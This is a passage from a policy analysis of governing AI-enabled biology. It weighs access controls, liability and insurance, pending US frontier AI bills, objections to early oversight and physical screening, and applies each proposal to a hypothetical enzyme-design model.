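Past experience gives scientists reason to distrust such committees. Bloomfield and colleagues note that ethics boards regularly weigh the risks and benefits of studies far outside their members' expertise. Under earlier dual-use policies, committees had to judge whether a more infectious pathogen was "reasonably anticipated", and two committees could easily disagree. The proposed solution is to replace judgement with a list that specifies which viruses, measurements and quantities of data count. That should make decisions faster and more consistent. But like the old lists of agents, the new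 list would miss anything new, so the board would have to update it often.

### When someone asks to use a powerful tool

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check who wants to use it. RAND's report recommends tiered access, in which anyone can use ordinary tools and data but only verified scientists can use the riskiest. Anthropic already limits access in a similar way. In August 2026 it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs, and that the company was withholding protein design in its most capable model from general access.

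With verified access, a developer learns who is using a tool and for what, which neither a drug regulator nor a DNA supplier learns. Verified access would be most valuable if developers restricted the riskiest tools and left the others open. They do not seem to do this at present. The worldwide survey of biological tools that Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between a tool's openness and its potential for misuse.

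A developer that controls access to an AI tool has to pay for servers and identity checks. Users lose time, and some lose access. A retired professor or a scientist at a little-known institute in a poor country may have good reasons to use a tool but no employer that the developer recognises. This is a serious objection, because restrictions could favour rich universities for reasons unrelated to safety. A credential that many developers accepted would help, especially if applicants could get one without a famous employer and appeal against a refusal, but it would not restrict the use of models that people have already downloaded.

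### When harm leads to a claim

Someone who may have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Insurers can strengthen that incentive by charging careless customers more or requiring precautions as a condition of cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* considers how this might work when one company supplies the model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. The developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the work, but none of them has complete information.

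Before agreeing to cover any of the three, an insurer could ask for information, including about private research that no agency reviews. Policyholders would pay for this through their premiums.

Liability works less well for very large disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a one in 10,000 risk each year of an outbreak that would cost $10 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $5,000, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the law made it buy $1 billion of insurance, the insurer's expected loss would be $100,000 a year. The premium would give the company a much stronger incentive to prevent an outbreak if the insurer could tell good precautions from bad ones, though nine tenths of the expected harm would still be uninsured.

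An infectious disease crosses borders, and victims might struggle to prove which laboratory or model was responsible. Liability and insurance are therefore better suited to ordinary laboratory accidents, where the damage is limited and the cause is easier to find, than to deliberate attacks.

Some legislators want to strengthen liability anyway. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

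### Bills in the US Congress

The leading federal proposals concern frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status | Who would examine models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
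| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability when a model does unintended harm to outsiders |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | New bill in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | July version in committee; revised version published since | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

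The SAFE AI Act would do the most at the research stage. Evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff used it, which would settle the question of internal use that European lawyers dispute. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities. However, most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

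The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding.

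That version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. None of the three proposals in the table would now override stronger state laws.

Passage of the three bills is far from certain. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

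Campaigners and companies favour different rules. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

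Companies would bear most of the direct costs of these bills, although the SAFE AI Act would also need many skilled government evaluators. More basically, the bills cover the wrong size of model for biology. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as California, which is far too high to cover ESM3. The bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but does not mention lowering it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a separate bill with the same threshold, under which developers would have to hand over training data, code and model weights on request.

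Supporters can reply that most evidence of uplift concerns large language models, and that testing these models together with biological tools would show some of what the combination can do. Such testing would still place no duties on the developers of the biological tools.

Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill best known for its rules on DNA screening, would require the White House to look for gaps in biosecurity oversight and plan how to consolidate it. The Federation of American Scientists argues for a single agency in *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026). Responsibility is now spread across dozens of agencies, and each tends to look for problems that its existing tools can handle. The Federation calls this the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching where the light is best. It would explain why several competent authorities can each examine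 part of a project while none examines the model. But a single agency could make the same mistake everywhere at once, so it would need outside reviewers.

In September 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill directing the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to strengthen protections for biotechnology and sensitive genomic data (Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). The bill could reduce the risk of theft from companies that keep their models private. OpenAI has endorsed three more bills: the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (CINA Radio (2026), in *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats*). If Congress sets common standards for biological data, adding a hazard level to each dataset would cost relatively little.

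### The case against acting earlier

Every check takes time, which can delay urgent research on disease. NIH's data-access committees can take months to answer a request for genetic data, and applicants have found it hard or impossible to appeal. Fixed deadlines would help, but a short average delay can hide long waits for some laboratories. If a classification tool sent one project in 200 to a committee for 30 days and cleared the rest immediately, the average delay would be under four hours. But a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, and may be developing a new vaccine, might wait 30 days every time.

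Open science would suffer too, because scientists check each other's work by rerunning it, and small laboratories depend on data and models that others give away. Guerra described the openness of biology as "a good thing" and suggested building large new public datasets while restricting only those most useful for misuse. That compromise is sensible if few datasets are restricted. Officials have a reason to restrict more, because the public will blame them for an attack but will hardly notice a cure that arrives late or never. Any law should therefore make them justify each new restriction and review existing ones.

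Vague definitions make both problems worse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework for frontier AI that tied evaluations and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. It also noted that there are no agreed methods for evaluating biological capabilities. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

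The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, defines a catastrophe partly as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But it treats protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to calculate whether they do. A narrow list of datasets is easier to apply than that standard, though evidence for what belongs on the list is still limited.

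Finally, work could move abroad. Developers in dozens of countries have produced biological AI tools, and a model published in one country is available in all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The problem is probably less severe for rules on data, because measuring dangerous viruses requires special facilities and trained staff, which are harder to move than a computer file. It is most severe for rules on releasing models, since a strict country could burden its own scientists while its residents downloaded a similar model from elsewhere.

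### Physical checks and resilience

Supporters of checking physical steps instead can answer many of these objections. A design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and a DNA supplier or automated laboratory can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from a supervised model, an old download or a foreign model. This approach doesn't require anyone to define a dangerous model, and it leaves scientists free to compute and publish. There is also far less to check, because people make only a tiny fraction of what they design. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants sweeping reform, also wants better security across the whole step from digital design to physical material, and regards sequence screening as only a narrow part of that security.

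This argument depends on how well the checks work, and they are still patchy. Physical checks also give no warning that a new model has made many dangerous designs possible at once, so suppliers could be unprepared.

Resilience means limiting the damage from an outbreak through early detection, rapid production of vaccines and treatments, and spare hospital capacity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a way to discourage attacks, because an attacker gains less if the target can contain the disease quickly. RAND's report also presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

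The best argument for resilience is that it works without anyone having to predict the threat. The same vaccine factory is useful against an attack, a laboratory accident or a natural epidemic, whether or not AI was involved, and it still works if regulators fail to spot a dangerous model. Resilience does not require scientists' permission or depend on other countries' laws. Money spent on it would be worthwhile even if the sceptics were right and AI added very little risk.

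But resilience helps only after people have fallen ill, and it may not deter someone who wants to cause fear or does not expect to survive. A new vaccine can take months, even with a factory ready. The report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues covers the governance of biological data and AI tools as well as resilience. A government with a limited budget could reasonably spend most of it on detection and vaccines, but that would be no reason to reject a short risk assessment by grant applicants, which costs very little in comparison.

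### What each proposal would require of the detergent model

The table assumes that each proposal applies wherever the university is. Where a proposal leaves details open, the entry describes a moderate version.

| Proposal | What the university group would have to do |
|---|---|
| Designation under the EU AI Act | Almost certainly nothing, because the Commission would have to find that the model was general-purpose and had high-impact capabilities |
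| Revised EU Guidelines | Nothing, if the compute threshold stayed, since the model used less than a hundredth of it |
| Amended Article 51 | Nothing, unless the Commission found the model as dangerous as the most capable ones |
| EU export list | Check whether the list covers the model before sharing it outside the EU |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Classify any new measurements, probably as level 0, with no limits on access |
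| Funder conditions | Write a short risk assessment with the application and update it before release |
| Institutional review | Fill in a questionnaire and wait for the committee to confirm the answer |
| Verified access | Nothing for a low-risk model; a high-risk one would have to stay on a server, with checks on users |
| Liability | Nothing in advance, though records of sensible precautions would help in a lawsuit |
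| Insurance | Tell the university's insurer about the model, and possibly pay a higher premium |
| US frontier AI bills | Nothing; the model used less than a hundred-thousandth of the July FRONTIER Act's threshold |

The paperwork might take a few days, and the group could still publish its model for anyone to download. This level of oversight is about right for research on a laundry enzyme. The paperwork would take less time if the funder and the university accepted the same form.

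Suppose the group starts a second project to design a vaccine, and trains the model further on new measurements of a virus that infects people. These data would be at a higher level, so the group would need approval to use them and would have to train the model in a secure environment. The funder and the committee would have a reason to ask for details, and the group might have to offer the new version only to verified users. The frontier AI bills would still not apply, because the extra training would add very little computation.
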